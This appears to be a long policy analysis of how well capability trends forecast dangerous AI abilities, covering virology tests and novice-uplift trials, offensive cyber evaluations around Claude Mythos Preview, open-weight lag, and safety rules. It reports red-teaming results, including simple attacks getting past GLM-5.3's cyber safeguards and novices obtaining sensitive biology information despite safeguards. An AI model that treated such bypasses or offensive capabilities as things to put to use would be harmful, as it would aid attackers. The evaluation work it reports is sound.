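METR has also started testing work that a program can't score. Kinniment and colleagues' November update included tasks in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to rate. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These two grades show improvement but give little indication of how fast it is happening. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish.

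Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. The two have roughly equal ECI scores, so a conversion from index scores to task lengths, like Naam's, would give them about the same horizon.

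A high average score with no complete successes resembles the results of exact-match scoring, which gave no credit for partly correct answers and so made some abilities seem to appear suddenly. An employer who looks only at finished work may likewise see little progress for a long time and then a lot.

Freelance work may already have gone through such a change. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real paid projects and measures how often judges consider the result at least as good as a human professional's. In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which introduced the benchmark, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, also available that autumn, each scored about 21 percent. These are complete projects judged by people,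 so rapid progress is not limited to problems whose answers a program can check.

### Two ways to read the gap

A skeptic can reasonably conclude that METR's curve overstates present danger. An attack that requires days of unsupervised work, with no clear signal of success, is probably further off than a 40-hour horizon suggests. OpenAI's data and Epoch AI's trial both support this. But if the gap between benchmark performance and real work were constant, it would only delay such an attack, and anyone relying on the trend would still have to measure the delay for that specific dangerous task.

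The evidence better fits a second reading, in which ability at real work follows several trends of its own, most of which nobody measures well. Even inside one company, no single correction factor works for both monitoring a training run and writing the code that serves a model. Ability to complete freelance projects rose sixteenfold in about a year, while no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on any task. A regulator who divided every benchmark horizon by 33 would have been too cautious about some kinds of work and not cautious enough about others.

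This weakens the trend argument's fourth premise, that the curve tracks dangerous abilities or at least rises as they do. It gives only limited support to the surprise argument, because regular measurements of real work might also be steady. OpenAI has proposed that AI companies publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up AI development, but EconoTimes reports that OpenAI gave no date for its own next update.

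## When models matched expert virologists

Anyone trying to start an epidemic would have to do difficult laboratory work correctly, so practical virology is one of the abilities regulators most want to track. In April 2025 an OpenAI model outscored nearly all the expert virologists who had taken a test of these laboratory skills. The result was clear and public, but researchers still can't say when, or whether, that year's models became dangerous.

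### The test and the experts

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures how well someone can diagnose problems in complicated laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, created it with the Center for AI Safety and researchers at two universities, who consulted virologists, according to TIME's *New Lab Partner*. Each question offers between 4 and 10 statements, and test-takers get credit only if they pick out all the true ones. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

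Götting and colleagues (2025), who introduced the test, found that virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own areas, while o3 scored 43.8 percent. When they compared o3 with each expert on questions in that expert's specialty, o3 outscored 94 percent of the experts.

All-or-nothing scoring makes the gap look wider. If a question has five statements and the judgments are independent, a score of 22.1 percent means judging about 74 percent of the statements correctly, and a score of 43.8 percent means judging about 85 percent correctly. The rules also put the experts at a disadvantage, since a virologist with a failing experiment can usually ask a colleague and take longer than half an hour. Even so, a model available to ordinary subscribers gave better answers than almost every specialist.

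### A forecast more than five years out

In the months before o3's release, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to predict, among other things, when a model would do as well on the VCT as the best of five teams of virologists. Of the experts, 78 percent had doctorates, and 59 percent had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most participants didn't expect a model to match the top team until after 2030. Working with SecureBio, the institute then found that o3 could already do it.

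The experts also estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent, or about one such epidemic every 330 years. Assuming that a model matched the top team by early 2026, they gave a median of 1.5 percent, or about one every 67 years.

The 1.5 percent estimate puts a lot of weight on a test score. The same experts put the risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. The difference between the two estimates is too small to mean much, but one would expect the influenza scenario to raise the risk far more than a good test result would.

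The institute's next panel seems to have been less worried by the score. o3 had already met the earlier study's condition when the institute surveyed 77 forecasters after August 2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that this panel's median for 2028 was again 0.3 percent, even though its definition also covered outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion. Some members may not have known about o3's result. Others may have counted on new safeguards, which the first panel had expected to undo most of the added risk. The score may also have looked less alarming once a model had reached it.

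### Safeguards before an answer

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model needs a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, if it crosses the threshold or if Anthropic can't show that it is well below the threshold.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how the company applied this rule. Anthropic had judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to be far enough below the threshold. But that model had improved somewhat on related tests, and Anthropic expected later models to approach or cross the threshold. It therefore decided to apply the protections to its next most advanced model before knowing whether that model would need them. Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better on some of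 the tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried.

Anthropic released Opus 4 in May with tighter security around the model's weights and separate AI systems that watch for and block help with biological weapons. The company said it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed these protections and might remove them if further testing showed they were unnecessary. It also said that as models approach a capability threshold, it takes longer to determine whether they have reached it.

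OpenAI's High threshold is the point at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In June 2025, two months after o3's virology result, the company still placed o3 below that threshold, the technology site BGR reported. On 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and run code, and treated it as High. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition. It explains that OpenAI's earlier models were already "on the cusp", and that several seemingly minor increases in capability can together take a model across the threshold. Fortune (2025) reported that Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without safeguards.

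OpenAI's explanation describes what happens when a smooth trend meets a threshold whose position nobody knows: no single release stands out as the one that crossed it. The company's tests didn't even agree on whether its models had caught up with people:

| Test | Human score | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio | 40% (average) | All above, including GPT-4o |
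| 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols | 42% (median expert), 54% (expert consensus) | All below both |
| Multiple-choice questions about practical know-how | 63% (80th-percentile expert), 80% (expert consensus) | All above the first, all below the second |

OpenAI first released GPT-4o, which beat the human average on the virology questions, in May 2024, eleven months before o3. On the protocol questions, no model had reached the median expert even three months after o3's release. The date when AI matched the experts therefore depends on the test and the kind of expert.

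OpenAI repeated its reservation about the evidence when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. A year later, it was still "treating" its new models as High in biology.

### How much novices gained

Both companies' thresholds concern what a person can do with a model's help, which no test of the model alone can measure. Two controlled studies measured this directly with models from mid-2025, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, and got very different results.

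Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices computer-based biology problems. Some had only the internet, while others also had several AI models. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, the novices with AI did better than experts who had only the internet. Most participants (89.6 percent) reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks, but an effect this large is unlikely to be chance.

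The other study took place in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025 the nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to complete tasks modeled on the steps of producing a virus. They got high-level goals and safety training but no protocols. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report that 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent).

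AI probably helped somewhat. The group that had it was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69 percent of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. But so few people finished the whole sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial with these success rates would have detected the effect only about 36 percent of the time.

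Hong and colleagues suggest that advice useful to a virologist may not help a beginner much, because the beginner may not notice when it is wrong or know what to ask next. In their trial, the models often suggested the wrong materials for one of the tasks. The AI group submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the group without AI, but asked for the right ones at about the same rate. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. Many participants also made limited use of the models, and two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help.

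A model can become more helpful to novices after its release, as people get better at prompting it and outsiders build tools around it. This makes a crossing date even harder to find.

People with more training may gain more, although neither company's threshold for novices covers them. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a trial with Claude Mythos Preview in which biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on written plans when they had AI and 0.37 when they had only the internet. No plan was fully workable.

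### Why a bigger trial might not settle it

Anthropic's threshold covers models that "significantly assist" people, and OpenAI's covers models that could "meaningfully help" them, but neither phrase includes a number. Even if Hong and colleagues had proved that AI makes laboratory success 1.4 times as likely, the companies would still have had to decide whether that was significant.

Detecting small effects also requires large trials. Parry and colleagues' panel expected that 7 percent of the AI group would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 2,200 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing 7 percent from 5 percent. Fewer than 50 in each would be enough to distinguish 25 percent from 5 percent. A trial of affordable size can therefore show that models have become a great help to novices, but it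 can't reliably detect when they first start to help.

The results also arrive late. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the laboratory trial, writes for METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Its results appeared in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic had to decide what to do about Opus 4. Righetti points out that companies could once rule out some risks by showing that their models did worse than experts on biology tests. Now that models beat experts on most of those tests, a high score doesn't settle whether a model poses those risks.

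### What the trend could have told them

A skeptic can answer that the experts were surprised in April 2025 only because they hadn't looked at the trend. There is a good deal of truth in this, since GPT-4o's result on OpenAI's virology questions suggests that models had been catching up with specialists for some time, and the institute's panels had also underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. But nobody outside the project could have extrapolated scores on the VCT, because its makers published it the same month o3 came out.

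The companies came closest to a correct forecast. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic expected its models to be near or across the threshold soon, and three months later it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had crossed. This supports the trend argument, since following the trend gave Anthropic time to build its safeguards. But Anthropic gave no date more specific than "soon", and nobody can check the forecast of a crossing because nobody knows whether Opus 4 crossed.

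Even a perfect forecast of the score would have been a poor basis for predicting harm. Suppose someone in 2024 had predicted that a model would match the best team of virologists in April 2025. By the first panel's estimates, they should have expected the yearly risk of a severe epidemic to rise fivefold. But when novices used the same model in a laboratory that summer, it gave them at most a modest advantage.

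Forecasters made the opposite mistake about the laboratory trial. The median member of Parry and colleagues' panel expected 27 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. The virologists on the panel expected 40 percent and the superforecasters 16 percent, though the groups were too small for a firm comparison. When the panel learned the results, its median estimate of outbreak risk fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. In a single year, forecasters had underestimated how well models would score and overestimated how much they would help in the laboratory. Closer attention to the trend in scores would have corrected the underestimate, but it might well have led forecasters to expect even more help in the laboratory than they did.

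Turning a score into a probability of harm also requires estimating how many people would attempt an attack, which steps would stop them and how many of those steps a model makes easier. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argue that a confident assessment of the risk requires both a sound account of how AI could increase it and a robust way to test that account. Their co-author Sayash Kapoor also wrote *AI as Normal Technology* with Narayanan. Their demand is reasonable, but meeting it takes time, and a company with a finished model has to act before the evidence is complete.

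Righetti separates two decisions a forecast might inform: when to start building safeguards and when they have to work reliably. The trend in test scores was good enough for the first decision in 2025. For the second, Righetti recommends running large trials about twice a year and having safeguards ready before a trial shows they are needed. This schedule assumes that a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it can no longer do once it has published the weights.

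## Claude Mythos Preview and the growth of cyber capability

Researchers can follow AI's progress much more closely in cybersecurity than in laboratory work. A program can check within moments whether an attack on a test system worked, while trials with people take months to show whether an AI model helps a novice in the laboratory. If a measured trend can give useful warning of any dangerous ability, it should do so in cybersecurity. That expectation was tested on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to it because of its cyber ability.

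### Doubling times for cyber tasks

The main official estimates come from AISI, which tests models on a suite of small, self-contained tasks (96 by July 2026). In each task, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI calculates time horizons from the results much as METR does, usually at 80 percent success. It timed people on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

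AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* set out the public baseline in December 2025. Models completed apprentice-level tasks 50 percent of the time on average, up from just over 10 percent in early 2024. These tasks suit someone with one to three years of experience. The report also said that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that AISI had estimated the previous November that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February, AISI had privately revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Task length grows 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second.

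Researchers outside government found similar slopes. In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) tested models from the previous five years on five sets of tasks, with individual tasks that would take experts from half a second to 25 hours. A later study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, involved ten professional security experts. The Decoder reports its results in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

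| Estimate | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | 50% | About 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026, models since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus, models since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus, models since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |

The estimates agree much less about how long a task models could complete. Peters estimated six minutes for the best models of mid-2025. At his growth rate, that would reach about 18 minutes by February 2026, but Lyptus estimated roughly three hours for that month's leading models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. The tenfold difference equals more than sixteen months of progress at Peters's rate. Most of the difference probably comes from how the models were tested, since *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (Peters, 2025) lists among the limitations of Peters's first study that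 each model got only one attempt.

Token budgets matter as much. Lyptus allowed two million tokens per task. When it re-ran GPT-5.3 Codex's failures with ten million, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, according to the summary *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. That is 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at Lyptus's recent rate, although some of the gain may come from giving the model a second try. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare old and new models.

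AISI checked whether its 4.7-month estimate depended on any one model, and found that leaving out any single model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The tasks are a weaker point, because only six would take an expert eight hours or more, few people had attempted those six, and the longest takes 12 hours.

### A model that Anthropic held back

A vulnerability is a weakness in software, and an exploit uses that weakness to make the software do something it shouldn't. Anthropic said Mythos Preview was "strikingly capable" at both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies and other defenders access to the model and up to $100 million in credits for searching their own software.

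Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, later explained Anthropic's reasoning. They call Mythos Preview the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Given how fast AI was improving, Anthropic expected many other models to gain the same ability and wanted to give defenders a head start. So Anthropic was itself relying on a trend in competitors' capabilities when it restricted the model.

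Mythos Preview's hacking ability seems to have come more from general improvement than from specialized training. The model outperformed Opus 4.6, then only two months old, at many tasks besides hacking. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar level within weeks, and AISI then warned that cyber capabilities were emerging from general gains in AI, according to gentic.news. A regulator watching for companies that train models to hack would therefore have found little.

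AISI published its own tests about a week after Anthropic's announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeds 73 percent of the time at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Comparing this with December's headline figure of 50 percent at apprentice level may exaggerate the progress made in those four months, because AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens on the expert tasks, twenty times its usual limit, and the 50 percent was an average.

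AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack in many connected steps. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens each. It completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

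Whether this counts as a jump depends on the measure. The average number of steps completed rose by six, while complete takeovers went from none to three. Like exact-match scoring, long chains can make a small improvement look like a jump. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a 96.3 percent chance of success at each step to finish three runs in ten, and a 98.4 percent chance to finish six in ten. Defenders of real networks have good reason to care about complete takeovers, but forecasters would learn more from the number of steps completed.

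The range is also easier to attack than a well-run company's network. It has no defenders or security tools, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. At first, the model failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment.

AISI later received a newer checkpoint, a version from later in the same model's training, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few runs, the improvement on The Last Ones could be luck. A model with a true success rate of 45 percent would complete three or fewer runs in about a quarter of ten-run sets, and six or more in about another quarter. The Cooling Tower result is harder to dismiss as luck because no earlier model had completed that range. AISI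 concluded that notable jumps in capability don't always require a new model release.

### Seven months ahead, more or less

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both came out well above AISI's two trends, but AISI could not determine how far above because its test suite did not have enough hard tasks. Even with the 2.5-million-token limit, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and the sixth as well once AISI lifted the limit. Without the limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

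The best estimate of how far Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend comes from Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index using a version of the method behind the ECI. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. If Mythos Preview were also seven months ahead on AISI's scale, where the length of tasks that models can do doubles every 4.7 months, it could do tasks nearly three times as long as expected, with an interval of 1.6 to almost 7 times.

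Much of the measured lead comes from a few benchmarks, including two that researchers had released only recently because the older ones were too easy, which is a reason for caution about the exact figure. Some people saw no jump because several of the first comparisons used nearly saturated tests, and others used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview that really was about as good as GPT-5.5.

METR's software tasks would have given little sign of this. AISI calculated that METR's 80 percent horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, and that adding Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time only to 4 months. METR's suite was nearly saturated too, so it may have missed a jump in general ability. But a regulator who relied on METR's trend to judge cyber risk would have seen nothing unusual in April.

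In May, AISI thought it unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Progress has continued since then. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models solved AISI's hardest range in every completed run. The range has stronger security, and AISI had not deliberately planted a route through it. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the public versions would not do as well.

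### An old ability and a new budget

The seven-month lead is mostly in building exploits. For finding vulnerabilities, Epoch AI could find no benchmark that models had not already saturated, so it looked at the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organizations. That number was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw.

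Much of that spike may be due to spending. Glasswing paid for a lot of searching, and nobody knows what older models would have found with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms. The startup AISLE says even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at this work, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

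Such findings strengthen the argument from capability surprise, though skeptics took them as evidence of hype. If models from 2025 could already find many of these flaws, then products on sale already had a dangerous ability, and people learned its extent only when somebody spent heavily on looking. A curve of benchmark scores against release dates would not show that, because the models hadn't changed.

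### Who had expected it

Few people had published a dated forecast of cyber ability, so it is hard to say who was wrong. But Pimpale and colleagues forecast that the best agents would score 66 percent on the Cybench benchmark in early 2026. Mythos Preview essentially saturated the benchmark that April, so their forecast looks too low, even allowing for the extra months.

AISI describes its fitted curve as "not a future prediction", and in May it said the evidence could not show when AI would reach any particular threshold. In July, however, it described the gains by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as among the largest it had seen since testing began.

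Officials had some private notice, because AISI knew by February that cyber progress had sped up and it tested Mythos Preview before deployment. The public had less information. Before April, the latest official estimate was from December, when AISI reported that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. AISI published its estimate of a faster rate a month after Anthropic's announcement. A company that used the December report to plan its 2026 security budget would have assumed that task lengths would grow about half as much over the year as AISI privately expected.

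The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning in June about AI models specialized for cyber attacks. *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on 23 June that the alliance thought these models were only months away. By then Mythos Preview had been publicly known for eleven weeks, and Anthropic had already released a modestly better successor, Mythos 5. The warning was still about right as a forecast of when attackers would get similar tools.

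### How soon open models caught up

Anyone can download an open model's weights and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw the model once it is released. The lag between the best closed models and the best open ones is therefore roughly the time defenders have to prepare.

AISI found that open models released between January and September 2025 lagged the frontier by 6 to 10 months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, puts the lag at 4 to 7 months. The leading open model at the time, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched Opus 4.6 on 70 narrow tasks and Opus 4.5 on the ranges. Only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level, and AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has so few ranges. Lyptus had found a lag of 5.7 months for an earlier Z.ai model. CAISI, the US government's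 Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025, so its lag in cybersecurity was in line with its overall lag.

In July, AISI warned that this record did not show whether open models would reproduce the jumps of April. Open models did reproduce them, within the expected time. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was public by 17 September, 163 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber ability that day. Fasano and colleagues consider GLM-5.3 comparable to Mythos Preview in that both can build exploits from start to finish. In their simulated tests, simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which could bias the comparison, but CAISI also found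 GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open model.

Epoch AI's index places GLM-5.3 slightly lower. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give these scores:

| Model | Available | Cyber index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | By mid-September 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 (limited) | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 171 |

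Barry estimates the lag from such scores in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, though some models' scores rest on only a few tests. A second open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, then removed most of the doubt about whether open developers had caught up with Mythos Preview. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matches Mythos 5, from June, on three new and better-secured ranges. Moonshot published the weights in November, seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and AISI says the lag has "broadly held".

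Open models are also cheaper to run. At list prices, a 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model. DeepSeek's model was considerably weaker on the range, but its low price would let an attacker afford many more failed attempts. On narrow tasks that it and Opus 4.5 could always solve, DeepSeek's model cost 28 cents a task, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

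### What the trend was worth as a warning

A skeptic can make a respectable case from these numbers. On Epoch AI's trend line, a model as good as Mythos Preview was due around November 2026, so anyone who extended that line at the start of the year would have correctly expected such a model by the end of it. Several groups had already found that cyber horizons were doubling about every five months. That was enough reason to start fixing old software and training staff, work that was worth doing whether the model came in April or November.

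The trend line was less useful for predicting dates. Counting from AISI's December report, it implied a wait of about eleven months for a model as capable as Mythos Preview, which arrived after four. Epoch AI's interval for the size of the model's lead over the trend would put the expected date anywhere from July 2026 to May 2027. Epoch AI also drew the line in June 2026, after Mythos Preview had appeared, and partly with benchmarks that hadn't existed the previous winter. At AISI's February doubling rate, a safety buffer of one doubling would have been too small to cover a seven-month lead.

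The open models' lag behind closed ones was a much better guide than the slope. Using AISI's range of 4 to 7 months, a planner in July could have predicted that attackers would have something like Mythos Preview between August and November, and GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro both arrived in that window. But this kind of forecast is possible only after a closed model has shown the ability, so it gives no warning of the first model to have it.

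Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, and defenders had little time to fix them. Somebody has to check each one, write a repair and get users to install it. Defenders had about 23 weeks to do this before GLM-5.3 came out, and only a few weeks before GPT-5.5. However, the skeptics are right that GPT-5.5's launch brought no catastrophe, and Epoch AI considers that model much weaker than the final Mythos Preview at building exploits.

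Software maintainers had even those weeks only because Anthropic reached this level first and chose to hold its model back. Nobody could have predicted that choice from a trend in task lengths. If Z.ai had reached this level first and published the weights, as it did in September, maintainers would have had no head start.

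## Safety rules that rely on capability forecasts

Anthropic decided on its own to hold back Mythos Preview. Safety rules are meant partly to make such decisions depend less on a single company's judgment, and some rules and proposals now rely on a forecast or a measured trend. A wrong forecast would do much more damage under some of them than under others.

### The EU's forecasting duty

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that companies that sign get less paperwork and more legal certainty. The vice-chairs of the drafting groups included Markus Anderljung, first author of the 2023 white paper that made the surprise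 argument, and Anka Reuel, a co-author of the 2024 paper that called for sounder evidence on AI and biological risk.

A company that signs the Code defines tiers of model capability for each major type of large-scale risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than its model has reached. The company then has to estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model above "the highest systemic risk tier already reached" by its existing models. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other companies. It also has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

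This duty assumes only that a company can say something useful about its own future models. Companies can do this better than outsiders because they see the results of new methods first. The Code also requires them to describe, in general terms, the techniques they plan to use to develop a model further over the next six months. A similar duty in 2023 could have given regulators early notice of reasoning models, which no public trend curve could have provided.

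If a company forecasts too late a date, it loses time to prepare, but it still has to assess each model fully before putting it on the market. It also has to apply a safety margin that allows for later improvements, tests that don't bring out everything a model can do, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. If the company can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, it has to act before going ahead.

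The Code is weaker on the timing of reviews. Companies must reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think the frameworks are out of date. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold in a year, so the Code depends heavily on companies noticing when an early review is due.

The forecasts may also be hard to check. A company can estimate when its models will cross a tier, but in 2025 neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could establish whether its newest models had crossed its biology threshold. Companies must give the EU's AI Office their unredacted frameworks within five business days of confirming them, but outsiders can score the forecasts only if companies publish them with specific timeframes.

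### Anthropic's threshold for the pace of progress

Anthropic's voluntary safety policy ties precautions to capability thresholds. Most thresholds describe what a model can do, but one in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, also covers how fast AI is improving. Anthropic will consider it met if AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. The second case has two conditions:

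1. Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
2. It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that further acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, the amount of computation and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, so effective computation grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

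The policy uses the past trend as a baseline, so the threshold works without anyone having to predict a trend break. But the result depends on measuring both the earlier and recent slopes well. METR estimated them at about 15 and 29 points a year on Anthropic's internal index. If the earlier slope was 18, the new rate is 1.6 times the old one, and if it was 12, the ratio is 2.4. A modest error in the baseline can therefore change whether Anthropic has met the first condition.

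Without the second condition, the rule would depend only on speed, and the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 might have counted as a sign of automated research. Anthropic had to judge the cause of faster progress again when Mythos Preview scored above the trend. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the company's statement that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research". Anthropic had interviewed the people involved but would not share the details. Outsiders can't verify that judgment, or METR's later estimate of how much of the company's speedup came from AI.

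Anthropic (2026) explains in its history of the policy that readers could have taken "double" in February's version to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant doubling the rate of progress in overall capabilities, which is much harder. Cotra's reasoning, which equates a doubled pace with ten times the labor, implies that doubling research labor alone would raise the overall pace by only 20 to 30 percent. Anthropic reported a larger speedup than that in September, so it would already have crossed the threshold if "double" referred to researchers' productivity.

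In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned sale of shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who quotes the filing, thinks METR's findings show that the company has already met it. The second condition supports her view, since it requires only that AI's role be plausible. It is more doubtful that the first condition has been met, because METR's range extends down to 1.3 and covers only well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to overall capabilities. Anthropic itself decides whether it has met the threshold.

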